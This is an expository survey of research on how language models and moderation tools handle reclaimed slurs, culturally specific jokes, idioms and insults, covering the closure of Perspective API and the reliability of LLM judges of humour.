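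An identity term can also trigger a flag by itself, at least in older tools. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Google's own early tests, Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested Perspective API on text written by language models. The tool correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". About 85% of its flags for that group were therefore wrong.

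This is compatible with Sachdeva and Boudol's finding that language models have higher thresholds for comments targeting gay people, because a system can miss attacks on gay people and also flag gay people's posts about themselves. Sachdeva and Boudol tested large language models on comments that target a group, whereas many of Perspective API's errors were on texts that merely mention one.

### Who decides that a slur is reclaimed?

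A moderator judging a reclaimed slur needs to know who is speaking and what they mean, but a short post often reveals neither. Speaker identity affects jokes too, but slurs provide more direct evidence on moderation.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the f-word for gay men, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. Six to nine people from the relevant community judged the posts for each slur. They said whether the use would be reclaimed if the author belonged to the community, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post if the author did belong and if the author did not.

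The annotators disagreed about almost everything. The table shows their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. It also shows the average gap between Perspective API's score for an identity attack and the share of annotators who would report the post:

| Slur | Agreement on reclaimed use | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
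| f-word | .10 | .31 | .30 |
| n-word | −.03 | .42 | .14 |
| b-word | .21 | .18 | .22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's scores were far closer to what annotators wanted for an outsider's post than for a Black author's. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. This fits Black users' accounts, cited by Chance and colleagues, of moderation systems suppressing their posts. The size of the gap is less certain, because Perspective API's score was not meant to equal the share of people who would report a post.

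The annotators are not a representative sample of their communities, because Chance and colleagues recruited them through groups for people working in AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Some disagreement arose because several posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and some used the b-word for an actual dog.

### An audit of Perspective API's possible successors

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used these 300 posts to compare eight newer systems with Perspective API. Four were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Chance and Chang took the community annotators' majority view of each post as correct, and counted every use as derogatory unless the majority considered it reclaimed.

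No system agreed reliably with the community labels. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −.10 to .30 across all three slurs. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, although its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Nearly every score for the n-word was below zero, and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was .04. Chance and Chang conclude that these systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities, which would fit the earlier findings on African American English.

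However, the n-word labels are a poor standard for this comparison because the annotators agreed about that slur no more than chance would predict. The majority label is therefore a poor guide to how another group of Black annotators would judge the same post, and even an excellent system would score close to zero against it. The audit does show that no system can reproduce these annotators' majority verdicts, but it can't separate the systems' failures from the annotators' disagreement. The gap between Perspective API's scores and what Black annotators wanted is better evidence of a problem with the n-word, because it doesn't require a single correct label for each post.

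Treating every use that isn't reclaimed as derogatory can also mislabel harmless posts. If annotators said that a post about smoking was not a reclaimed use of the f-word, the audit would label the post derogatory and count a system's "harmless" rating as an error.

### What a definition in the prompt can fix

Older moderation tools learned their definition of abuse from labelled examples. Many newer ones accept a written policy in the prompt, so a platform can change the rules without retraining the model. Chance and Chang tested this approach by adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. For ShieldGemma, they extended the hate-speech policy with a line allowing reclaimed uses of slurs.

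The additions helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse. The result for Omni-Moderation is hard to interpret because that service normally returns scores for fixed categories rather than written answers.

ShieldGemma's results show that a score can improve without better judgement. Its F1 score, which combines how many reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed, rose from .45 to .64. But the new policy lowered the estimated probability of a violation for both derogatory posts (by .06 on average) and reclaimed posts (by .13). For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal.

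An invented example shows why this raises the score. Suppose a system sees 60 reclaimed posts and 40 hostile ones:

| | Reclaimed posts flagged | Hostile posts flagged | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 50 |
| Amended policy | 25 of 60 (42%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 55 |

The system is no better at distinguishing reclaimed posts from hostile ones, since its flagging rates for the two still differ by eight percentage points. It is right more often because it now flags fewer posts of both kinds, and most of the posts are reclaimed. It also misses 20 hostile posts instead of 10.

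About 59% of the posts in the real audit were reclaimed, so a program that labelled every post reclaimed would have an F1 score of about .74, higher than ShieldGemma's .64. Where hostile posts are more common, flagging less would do more harm. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a set of English, Spanish and Italian tweets in which reclaimed uses of slurs were far rarer than other uses.

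Besides changing the definitions, the longer prompt for the general-purpose models told them to assume that the author belonged to the community, which the original prompt did not. The human annotators had made the same assumption when they judged whether a use was reclaimed. The models may therefore have improved because of this assumption rather than the definitions. Testing the two separately would settle this.

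The models' written explanations also changed. They repeated the supplied definitions even when the models reached the opposite verdict, and "reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. An explanation that closely follows the policy is therefore poor evidence that the model applied it correctly.

Wang and Song found a similar result for hate against women when they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. It doesn't mention immigrants, and one model missed more hostility towards them after the definition was added. Leaving a group out of a policy can therefore reduce that group's protection, and naming a group doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise attacks on it.

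Chance and Chang argue that transparent systems are easier to correct, because only systems with a policy in the prompt responded to changes. They class Llama Guard as a system that can't be steered this way. Hartmann and colleagues instead describe it as taking its definition from a policy prompt. If they are right, Llama Guard seemed rigid because of how the audit used it.

### What changes when Perspective API closes

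According to the notice on the Perspective API website, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and Google's team will not provide direct help with moving to another service. Platforms that used it must choose a replacement, and that choice may change what users can post. Perspective API was among the weakest systems in Chance and Chang's audit, so several alternatives would probably make fewer mistakes on reclaimed slurs. But the systems differ so much that a post removed by one platform may stay up on another that uses a different supplier.

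Researchers lose Perspective API as a common measure, though it was less stable than it appeared. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Sixty-one used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter pretraining text. Google retrained the tool without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. When other researchers rescored a popular set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A language model could therefore have looked safer only because researchers tested it later.

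The available replacements could repeat these problems. OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Detoxify, a widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Google's team released, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open model, but if its definition of abuse comes from a prompt, they also need to publish the prompt.

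Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study the tool's past mistakes and to compare new systems with it on the same texts, but not to run a new identity swap test, because that requires scoring new sentences.

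## How well do models judge jokes, idioms and insults from other cultures?

In most tests, models judge English and American material better than material from elsewhere. They find more of the implied harm in English jokes than in Arabic ones, and their verdicts on memes are closer to those of American annotators than to those of Indian or Chinese annotators. It is less clear how much of this difference is due to culture, because the tests also differ in language, in who supplied the labels and in how researchers chose the texts.

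### Missing the reference or applying another norm

A model can misjudge a foreign joke because it lacks the cultural knowledge the joke depends on. In one Arabic joke, the question is what a clever Sa'idi and Superman have in common, and the answer is that both are fictional characters. Sa'idis come from Upper Egypt, in the south of the country, and Egyptian jokes often portray them as stupid. To a reader unaware of this stereotype, the joke looks like a harmless line about a superhero. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) lists it as harmful, but only implicitly, because it contains no rude words.

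A model can also understand a text but judge it by a norm that local people don't share. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) includes a comment from Singapore that called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Most annotators in Australia and Britain labelled it hate speech, but most in Singapore did not. Singaporeans know who Malays are, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their judgement. A model that flagged the comment would agree with the majority in Australia and Britain but not in Singapore. However, Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the majority judgement there may not reflect the views of the people insulted.

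Supplying a fact the model may lack can show why its verdict was wrong. If a model flags the Sa'idi joke once the prompt explains the stereotype, it lacked knowledge; if it still calls the joke harmless, it probably applies a different norm. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses this design for more than 100 idioms per language, having models decide whether each idiom is literal or figurative with and without its definition. Studies of offence mostly rely on weaker evidence, such as a model's explanation or the pattern of its errors.

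### Jokes and idioms that need outside knowledge

Models miss references even in English. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, asked eight models to explain 600 English jokes, including 150 topical jokes about real people and events. The models, all since replaced, were two sizes each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. One joke attributed the detergent brand Tide's expensive Super Bowl advertising to its new "teenage snack food market", a reference to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. GPT-4o caught the reference, but GPT-4o Mini missed it and explained the joke as being about teenagers who eat messily.

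GPT-4o gave the best explanations, but no model reliably explained every type of joke. In a regression across all eight models, the odds of a good explanation were about 69% lower for topical jokes than for puns on a word with two meanings. But the odds for topical jokes were only about 6% lower than for other popular Reddit jokes, which needed no special knowledge. Most of the difficulty therefore came from something the two kinds of Reddit joke share, perhaps their more varied structure, rather than from the need for outside knowledge. Model size mattered far more, as the odds were about 5.5 times as high for the larger version of a model as for the smaller one.

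Chinese humour also poses language problems for models. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025) lists an earlier humour dataset, *Chumor*, whose jokes come from the Chinese online forum Ruo Zhi Ba. *Can Pre-trained Language Models Understand Chinese Humor?* (2024) gives a pun from another collection. In Mandarin, "pay quarterly" sounds like "stepfather" (*jifu*), and "pay monthly" sounds like "father-in-law" (*yuefu*). A model may miss this joke because it knows little about how the written words sound, even if it knows plenty about Chinese families and rents. Loakman and colleagues found the same weakness in English, where models had more trouble explaining puns on similar-sounding words than puns on one word with two meanings.

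Yu, Hu and Wan (2025) report in *CFunModel* that most language models handle Chinese humour poorly. They trained a model on more than 160,000 entries, including over 20,000 jokes from a Chinese joke forum. It outperformed popular models at recognising jokes and choosing replies in crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue, which suggests that a shortage of suitable training data is part of the problem. The advantage may be smaller on Chinese jokes from other sources, because training also teaches a model patterns particular to its data.

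A model's answers about idioms are easier to mark than its judgements of jokes, because an idiom has an accepted meaning. But a model can pass some idiom tests without knowing the meaning. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers are the meanings of randomly chosen idioms. Suppose the choices for "kick the bucket" were "to die", "very generous", "a narrow street" and "without warning". Only "to die" is a verb, like "kick", so a model could choose it without knowing the idiom. The benchmark also tested paraphrasing idioms and finding them in a sentence, and no model was best at every task.

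*When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (2026) avoids this shortcut by asking models, in Bangla, to explain 100 idioms in their own words. *Chengyu-Bench* (2025) makes the related criticism that fill-in-the-blank tests for Chinese idioms mainly measure whether a model can retrieve the right phrase. Even a correct explanation may not show knowledge of a particular culture. Related languages often share idioms, as *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (2026) points out, so a model could work out an unfamiliar idiom from a similar one in a language it handles better.

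### Implied harm in Arabic jokes

Sharshar and colleagues tested models on 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic jokes. Seven annotators labelled every joke as safe or harmful, and harmful jokes as explicit or implicit. The last two columns of the table follow from each model's overall accuracy and the number of jokes of each kind:

| Model | Explicit harm found: English / Arabic | Implicit harm found: English / Arabic | Safe English jokes flagged | Safe Arabic jokes flagged |
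|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% | 88% / 72% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% / 78% | 76% / 62% | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% / 69% | 65% / 48% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 79% / 66% | 79% / 47% | 5% | 2% |
| ALLaM-7B | 99% / 98% | 88% / 92% | 44% | 76% |

All four commercial models did worst on implicit harm in Arabic, though both Gemini models found more of the explicit harm in Arabic than in English. ALLaM, a small model specialised in Arabic, seems to do best on Arabic harm, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the safe Arabic jokes.

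The false flags help to distinguish the two failures. A model with a higher flagging threshold in Arabic should miss more harmful jokes and flag fewer safe ones. GPT-4o fits that pattern. GPT-5.2 missed more harmful Arabic jokes but also flagged more safe ones, which a change of threshold can't explain. It was worse at telling harmful jokes from safe ones, as one would expect if it missed some of the references.

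Sharshar and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found both failures, but didn't count them. For example, GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo in an English pun about a penis having "ups and downs" but called the joke harmless because it demeaned nobody. The annotators labelled it harmful. The disagreement could reflect different norms, since all seven annotators were native Arabic speakers and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa. But the study also gives two conflicting definitions of a harmful joke. The first requires that the joke use a sensitive theme to demean or target someone, while the second requires only sexual or other sensitive content that could cause discomfort. GPT-5.2's answer is correct under the first definition.

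The same people labelled both languages, which removes one possible cause of the gap between them, but the jokes still differ. Many of the English ones are puns from popular online collections, which may have been in the models' training data. The Arabic jokes contain fewer puns and come in several dialects. With memes, models may also have more trouble reading the Arabic text. GPT-5.2 found 88.5% of explicit harm in English memes but only 47.4% in Arabic ones, although recognising explicit harm should take little cultural knowledge.

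### The same posts in five countries

For their dataset, CREHate, Lee and colleagues had annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts, with five people per country judging each post. The majority labels of all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). The large language models that Lee and colleagues tested in 2023 tended to predict the labels from Australia, Britain and the United States more accurately than those from Singapore and South Africa.

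A shortage of non-English training text can't easily explain that result, because every post was in English. But the labels may differ for reasons other than norms. One joke likens the residents of Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, to monkeys. South Africa was the only country where most annotators labelled it as not hateful, perhaps because many of them didn't know the place. Most of the posts came from a collection that leans towards American content, so annotators outside the United States were probably more likely to have such gaps in knowledge. Lee and colleagues also recruited annotators through one website for Singapore, another for the United States and a third for the other countries. Singapore's labels were the most unusual, and its website may have attracted a different kind of annotator.

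Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, extended the comparison to other languages. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and at least five native speakers in each country's sample judged each meme. The five countries' majorities all agreed on 44% of memes. The table shows how often people called the memes hateful and how well vision-language models, which process images as well as text, matched their labels:

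| Country | Memes labelled as hate speech | Best model's accuracy | Average accuracy, models under 10 billion parameters | Average accuracy, models over 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 75.8% | 62.0% | 67.6% |
| Germany | 59% | 72.2% | 60.1% | 62.2% |
| Mexico | 55% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| China | 63% | 68.7% | 58.1% | 59.2% |
| India | 60% | 63.1% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

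These scores are poor for China and India. A program that called every meme hate speech would match 63% of the Chinese labels and 60% of the Indian ones, more than the larger models matched on average. The larger models were better than the smaller ones mainly at matching American labels, but this difference is only suggestive because the averages vary by about five points between setups.

Part of the gap may arise because annotators from different countries have different thresholds for calling a meme hateful. A model that understood every meme but flagged only the most hateful 40% could match at most 89% of the American labels and 77% of the Chinese ones, because the Chinese annotators flagged more memes. The choice of memes may also favour Americans, because the captions came from an English-language website. The dataset shows how people elsewhere judge that site's memes, so it is weak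 evidence of how well models judge memes made in India or China.

Culture also explains only part of the human disagreement. Bui and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five annotators from all the countries, and the two groups' majorities agreed on 79% of memes on average. American and Indian majorities agreed on 67%. Nationality therefore seems to add about 12 points to the 21% disagreement rate between small mixed groups. The regional majorities in D3CODE, the 21-country dataset described earlier, are similarly noisy.

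Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries why American and Indian labels differed. These people attributed 54% of the disagreements to social norms or sensitivity about minorities, which suggests different norms. They attributed 31% to historical context or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, which suggests missing knowledge. They attributed only 10% to ambiguity, which is hard to reconcile with the random groups. People asked to explain a disagreement between two cultures will probably look for a cultural reason, even when the disagreement arose by chance.

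Differences in knowledge can look like differences in norms. One meme was captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", and German annotators were the only group in which a majority called it hate speech. New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and to a fierce argument about refugees. Annotators elsewhere who had never heard of this could hardly have recognised the insult, and a model that copied their majority label would miss it too.

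### Insults in Bangla

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from social media. The models had to give each comment one of six labels: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. Most F1 scores were below .5, and the researchers conclude that models still struggle with hate speech in Bangla. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

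Other figures in the study look much better. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score was only about .44, but its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was about .76. An invented example shows how a model can get such different scores. Suppose 500 of 1,000 comments are not hateful, 400 are offensive and each of the other four labels applies to 25. A model labels the first 900 correctly but labels the remaining 100 offensive. It is right 90% of the time, and its chance-corrected agreement is .82. But its average F1 across the six labels is only .31, because it scores zero on four of them.

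If Hasan and colleagues averaged F1 in this way, the low scores mostly mean that models confuse kinds of abuse, which is a smaller fault than failing to notice abuse. The labels overlap. For example, annotators chose "violence" for a comment demanding that a man be beaten with shoes and thrown out of a cricket board, but "offensive" or "harmful" would also be reasonable. The models that the researchers retested scored higher when there were two labels instead of six.

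Larger models were not reliably better, although they were in the test of English jokes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed with the human labels more closely than GPT-4o Mini did. The gold labels came from three graduate students, so a model that disagreed with them might still agree with many other Bangla speakers. The study has no comparable English test, so it can't show how much Bangla itself lowers the scores.

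### LLM judges and annotators from 12 countries

The same problem arises when LLMs judge other models. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, to judge short scenarios in English in which an AI system might be stereotyping people, encouraging a delusion or otherwise behaving badly. Annotators answered "yes", "partially" or "no". The majorities in all 12 countries gave the same answer on only one of 11 questions. Majorities in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were stricter than the others when a scenario invoked a stereotype.

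Claude Opus 4.5 matched the national majorities best, with a chance-corrected agreement of .633. Gemini 3 Flash was almost equal at .631 and gave the same answer as the majority 67.7% of the time. All four models did best in the countries where annotators agreed most, such as Nigeria. A poor match elsewhere may therefore mean that five annotators were too few to establish a local norm.

The scenarios may also have differed between countries, because Ayad and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapt them to local settings. One concerns *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness. People who read different scenarios can disagree without having different norms. The results concern an AI's conduct, so they are only indirect evidence of how LLM judges would rate a Nigerian or Filipino joke.

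### Does a local-language prompt or a named country help?

Little evidence so far suggests that prompting in the local language solves the problem. Bui and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model, meme language and type of input with English prompts, and the models matched American labels best in 42. The match with American labels was similarly high when the prompts were in the main language of another country. A prompt in Spanish does not specify that the model should apply Mexican norms, since people also speak Spanish in Spain, Argentina and the United States.

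Naming a country in the prompt specifies whose norms apply, but the model still has to know those norms. Lee and colleagues found that models had difficulty predicting hate-speech labels for a particular country. The models they tested date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. When a model lacks knowledge, supplying facts about a reference might help more than naming a country, but it would not by itself settle a difference in norms.

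Specialised training doesn't guarantee a solution either. Sharshar and colleagues tested ALLaM and two other models built for Arabic, and all three were less accurate on Arabic jokes than GPT-5.2. They were also smaller and older than GPT-5.2, so specialising in Arabic may still help.

### Language, culture or the test itself?

Singapore allows the opposite comparison to CREHate, with one society and several languages. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) compared models with human labels on 89 comments in English, Chinese and Malay. Agreement fell from 1.00 in English to .89 in Chinese and .65 in Malay for Microsoft's Phi-4. This may reflect the amount of text online, which is smallest for Malay, but two other models did not fit that pattern. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in Malay (.56, against .38 in both other languages), and the Chinese model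 Qwen2.5 scored lowest in Chinese. If the sample was evenly split, each language had only about 30 comments, so a few errors could change the order. The labelling also used machine translations into English, which may have lost some insults before any model judged them.

Ferrara found that the groups people attacked differed more between the three languages than the kinds of threat they attributed to those groups did. If so, a model mainly needs to know who the local targets are and what people call them. However, Phi-4 classified the threats, and it could have made them look more alike than they were by sorting those from all three languages into the same familiar categories.

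The amount of labelled data explains only a little of the difference in scores between languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained copies of Llama 3 8B on hate-speech data in 14 languages and tested each copy on all 14. With about 9,000 training examples each, copies tested on the language they were trained on had F1 scores of 96 for English, 91 for Arabic, 90 for German and 79 for Bengali. So Arabic is not always harder for a model than a European language. These scores don't fairly rank the languages, though, because different researchers built the test sets, using different sources and labelling rules.

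When Bokaei and colleagues tested copies on a language they had not been trained on, similarity between the training and test languages was the best predictor of success (a rank correlation of .46). Differences in dataset size mattered much less (−.19). Individual examples suggested that culture also plays a role. A copy trained on Spanish caught crude insults to feminists in Chinese but missed a historical allusion that belittled women by blaming the Yang family for an ancient emperor's ruined reputation. A copy trained on Korean did better on such comments. The researchers treat the role of shared culture as a hypothesis, because they chose the examples by hand and did not measure cultural similarity. The errors fit the pattern in the Arabic jokes, where models most often missed harm that a reader has to infer.

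## Whose sense of humour do models share?

The evidence so far does not link models' taste in jokes to any demographic group. When leading models pick the funniest of ten answers, they agree with one another more often than with the person given the same choice. They also pick fewer jokes about identity and politics than people do. But some models and scoring tools rate jokes that contain stereotypes slightly higher.

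### Picking the funniest of ten cards

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete the sentence on a black card with a phrase, often a crude one, from a white card. On the game's online test site, a player sees one black card and picks the funniest of ten white cards. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They told the models in the prompt that profanity and political incorrectness were acceptable because it was just a game. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different random order each time.

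The models picked the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. Claude matched players most often, and DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 least often.

A crude rule matched the player's choice 19.11% of the time, more often than any of the models. It ignored the black card and picked whichever white card had the best record in other rounds. However, the rule drew on 84,110 rounds of other people's choices, while the models were given no examples. The models may have done worse partly because they lacked information about which cards this audience likes.

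### What one player's pick can show

Each round records one person's choice, so nobody knows how often a second player would have picked the same card. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 18% is a poor score.

In an invented round, 28% of players would pick the favourite card and 8% would pick each of the other nine:

| Who picks the card | Chance of matching a randomly chosen player |
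|---|---|
| A judge who always picks the favourite | 28% |
| Another randomly chosen player | 13.6% |
| Someone picking at random | 10% |

No judge could score above 28% in rounds like this, and a model that scored 18% would agree with players more often than they agree with each other. The real figures could be similar. The popularity rule's success implies only that two players would agree at least about 11% of the time. The true rate may be much higher, but raters agreed very little about funniness in HaHackathon, which suggests that it isn't.

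Thousands of single picks can still show which topics players favour and which models agree with the players more often, but not that a model misjudged a particular joke.

Pairs of models chose the same card between 21.4% and 44.9% of the time, more often than any model matched the players. Fettach and colleagues suggest that models are converging on a shared sense of humour that differs from people's. This interpretation also depends on the missing figure, how often two players agree. If they agree only 14% of the time, most of the models match a player as well as another player would, and the difference is that the models' choices vary less.

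### Did the models match some players better?

Fettach and colleagues could link about half of the rounds to 824 identified players. They used an optional survey to compare match rates by gender, sexual orientation, race, politics, country and US state. They found no group that clearly stood out, but acknowledge that the test could not detect fine differences.

The test was weak because it had only about three rounds per identified player, so a group of 100 players would supply about 300. If a model's true match rate with that group were 16%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The study would probably miss a five-point gap between two groups of that size, even though five points is almost a third of the match rate. The players were also mostly Western and had chosen to play a game known for offensive jokes, so the results are weak evidence about people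 who avoid such humour.

### Position and topic

All five models favoured some positions in the list, whatever card was there. DeepSeek had the strongest position bias and favoured the third card, while Grok favoured the last. The reported test statistic implies that DeepSeek chose the third card at most about 23% of the time, compared with 10% for an unbiased judge.

The models also favoured different topics from the players. A card can have more than one topic:

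| Topic of the chosen card | Players | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily functions and gross-out humour | 21% | 31–40% | 24% |
| Sex | 24% | 29–38% | 15% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity, such as race, gender or disability | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

The models chose political and identity cards less often than those cards appeared among the options, so the gap between the models and human players isn't only due to the players seeking them out. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages such choices. That is plausible, but it would also have to explain why four of the models chose more sexual and bodily jokes than people did. Another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, assigned the topics, and the researchers checked only some of its labels by hand.

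Fettach and colleagues used position and topic to predict each model's choices without looking at the black card. The predictions were right 36.1% of the time for Grok but only 17.1% for GPT-5.2. Grok's choices therefore depended heavily on things that have little to do with how well a card completes the sentence.

Fettach and colleagues conclude that position and topic together explain a substantial share of the agreement between models. Shared tastes in topics may do so, but position bias can't, because the researchers compared one model's choices in the first play with another's in the second, when the same cards were in a different order. Two models that both tended to choose the third card would usually choose different cards, which would lower their measured agreement.

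### Models with different tastes

Models differ in what they judge funny. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, asked GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 to choose the funnier of two cards from the game's family edition. After removing choices that changed with card order or on repetition, they found 244 cases, fewer than 5% of the possible pairings, in which the two models chose opposite cards. This shows that some differences between the models are stable, but the filtering was too strict for the figure to estimate how often they disagree.

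Winter and Lakhany then tested whether Claude could predict GPT-4o's choices in 147 of these cases. Claude was right 25.9% of the time when told that GPT-4o was the judge, and 72.8% of the time when given examples of GPT-4o's earlier choices. The researchers had selected only cases in which the two models disagreed, so Claude could have done even better by always choosing the card it judged less funny. The higher score may therefore not mean that Claude had learned GPT-4o's preferences.

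*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared how native Japanese speakers and three models rated answers in *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punchline. Each answer was rated for funniness and five other qualities. People's funniness ratings were most closely linked to how relatable an answer was, while the models' were most closely linked to its novelty.

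The human ratings show why relying on novelty could mislead a judge. Some of the answers were popular punchlines that the researchers took from unrelated prompts. People rated these 2.38 out of 4 for novelty, slightly above the 2.32 for answers with an average number of votes. But the borrowed punchlines scored only 0.68 for funniness, compared with 1.91 for the answers with average votes. All the raters were native Japanese speakers, so the study can't show whether the models' taste differs from people's in general or only from that of Japanese speakers.

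### How reliable are LLM judges of humour?

Researchers often use LLM judges to compare joke-writing models because collecting human ratings is slow and expensive. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tried several ways of making these comparisons in *HumorRank* and rejected most of them.

Scores were the least useful because they varied little. When a judge rated four aspects of each joke, 88.5% of the combined scores were exactly 70 out of 100. For 30.8% of the news headlines used as prompts, every joke received the same score. With a single rating from 1 to 20, 82.7% of jokes scored between 13 and 16.

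Comparing two jokes at a time avoids this bunching of scores but has other problems. With an early prompt, about 62% of comparisons ended in ties, which Ajayi and Mitra reduced by telling the judge to call a tie only when two jokes were genuinely equal. A judge may also favour its own jokes. In a pilot with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked their own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one. For GPT-5 this is weak evidence of favouritism, because its jokes also won 84% of comparisons when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. Gemini's jokes won only 62.6% under Llama, so its preference for its own jokes looks more like bias, although its 87.5% figure is based on about 40 comparisons.

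Ajayi and Mitra chose Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges and had them identify the jokes' comic techniques while picking a winner or calling a tie. The two judges agreed on 82.9% of comparisons and ranked the nine joke-writing models almost identically. On 90 difficult pairs of jokes that three people also judged, Krippendorff's alpha was .33 to .45 between two people, .43 to .46 between Llama and one person, and .51 between the two LLM judges. Unlike the card game, this test also measured agreement between people, and Llama agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

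In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on 31.7% of them. An LLM judge matched the human consensus on 35 pairs (58.3%). This result is only suggestive because the study had so few people and pairs. If every pair had a clear winner, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight.

An LLM judge can therefore be unreliable about single jokes and still rank joke-writing models consistently, because random errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A bias that affects every comparison remains, and adding a second judge with the same bias won't reveal it. LLM judges also resemble each other outside humour. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three models' preferences between chatbot answers and found that the models agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70%.

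### Do stereotypes raise a joke's score?

Judges might share a bias in favour of stereotypes. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, tested for this with 10,000 joke setups from Reddit. The original jokes had stereotyped punchlines, but the setups were neutral. Six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, wrote five new punchlines for each setup.

Dogra and colleagues measured funniness in two ways. They trained one model to predict how many upvotes a joke would receive on Reddit, and they asked a general-purpose language model to label each joke "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious". The same general-purpose model also rated how stereotypical and how toxic the jokes were. The table shows averages across the six joke-writing models:

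| Type of joke | Average upvote-based score | Share labelled "hilarious" |
|---|---|---|
| Not stereotypical | .834 | 68.7% |
| Subtly stereotypical | .869 | 67.9% |
| Strongly stereotypical | .891 | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | .844 | 62.1% |
| Mildly toxic | .863 | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | .900 | 83.0% |

The upvote-based score was about 7% higher for the most stereotypical jokes than for the least, and the difference for toxicity was similar. This effect is small, since the rise for stereotypes was .057 and the scorer's typical error in predicting upvotes was about .68. The differences in the humour labels are larger, but subtle stereotypes did not improve a joke's label, and the rater labelled most jokes of every kind hilarious. Across all the jokes, the correlation between the humour label and the stereotype rating was only about .10, and for toxicity it was .21.

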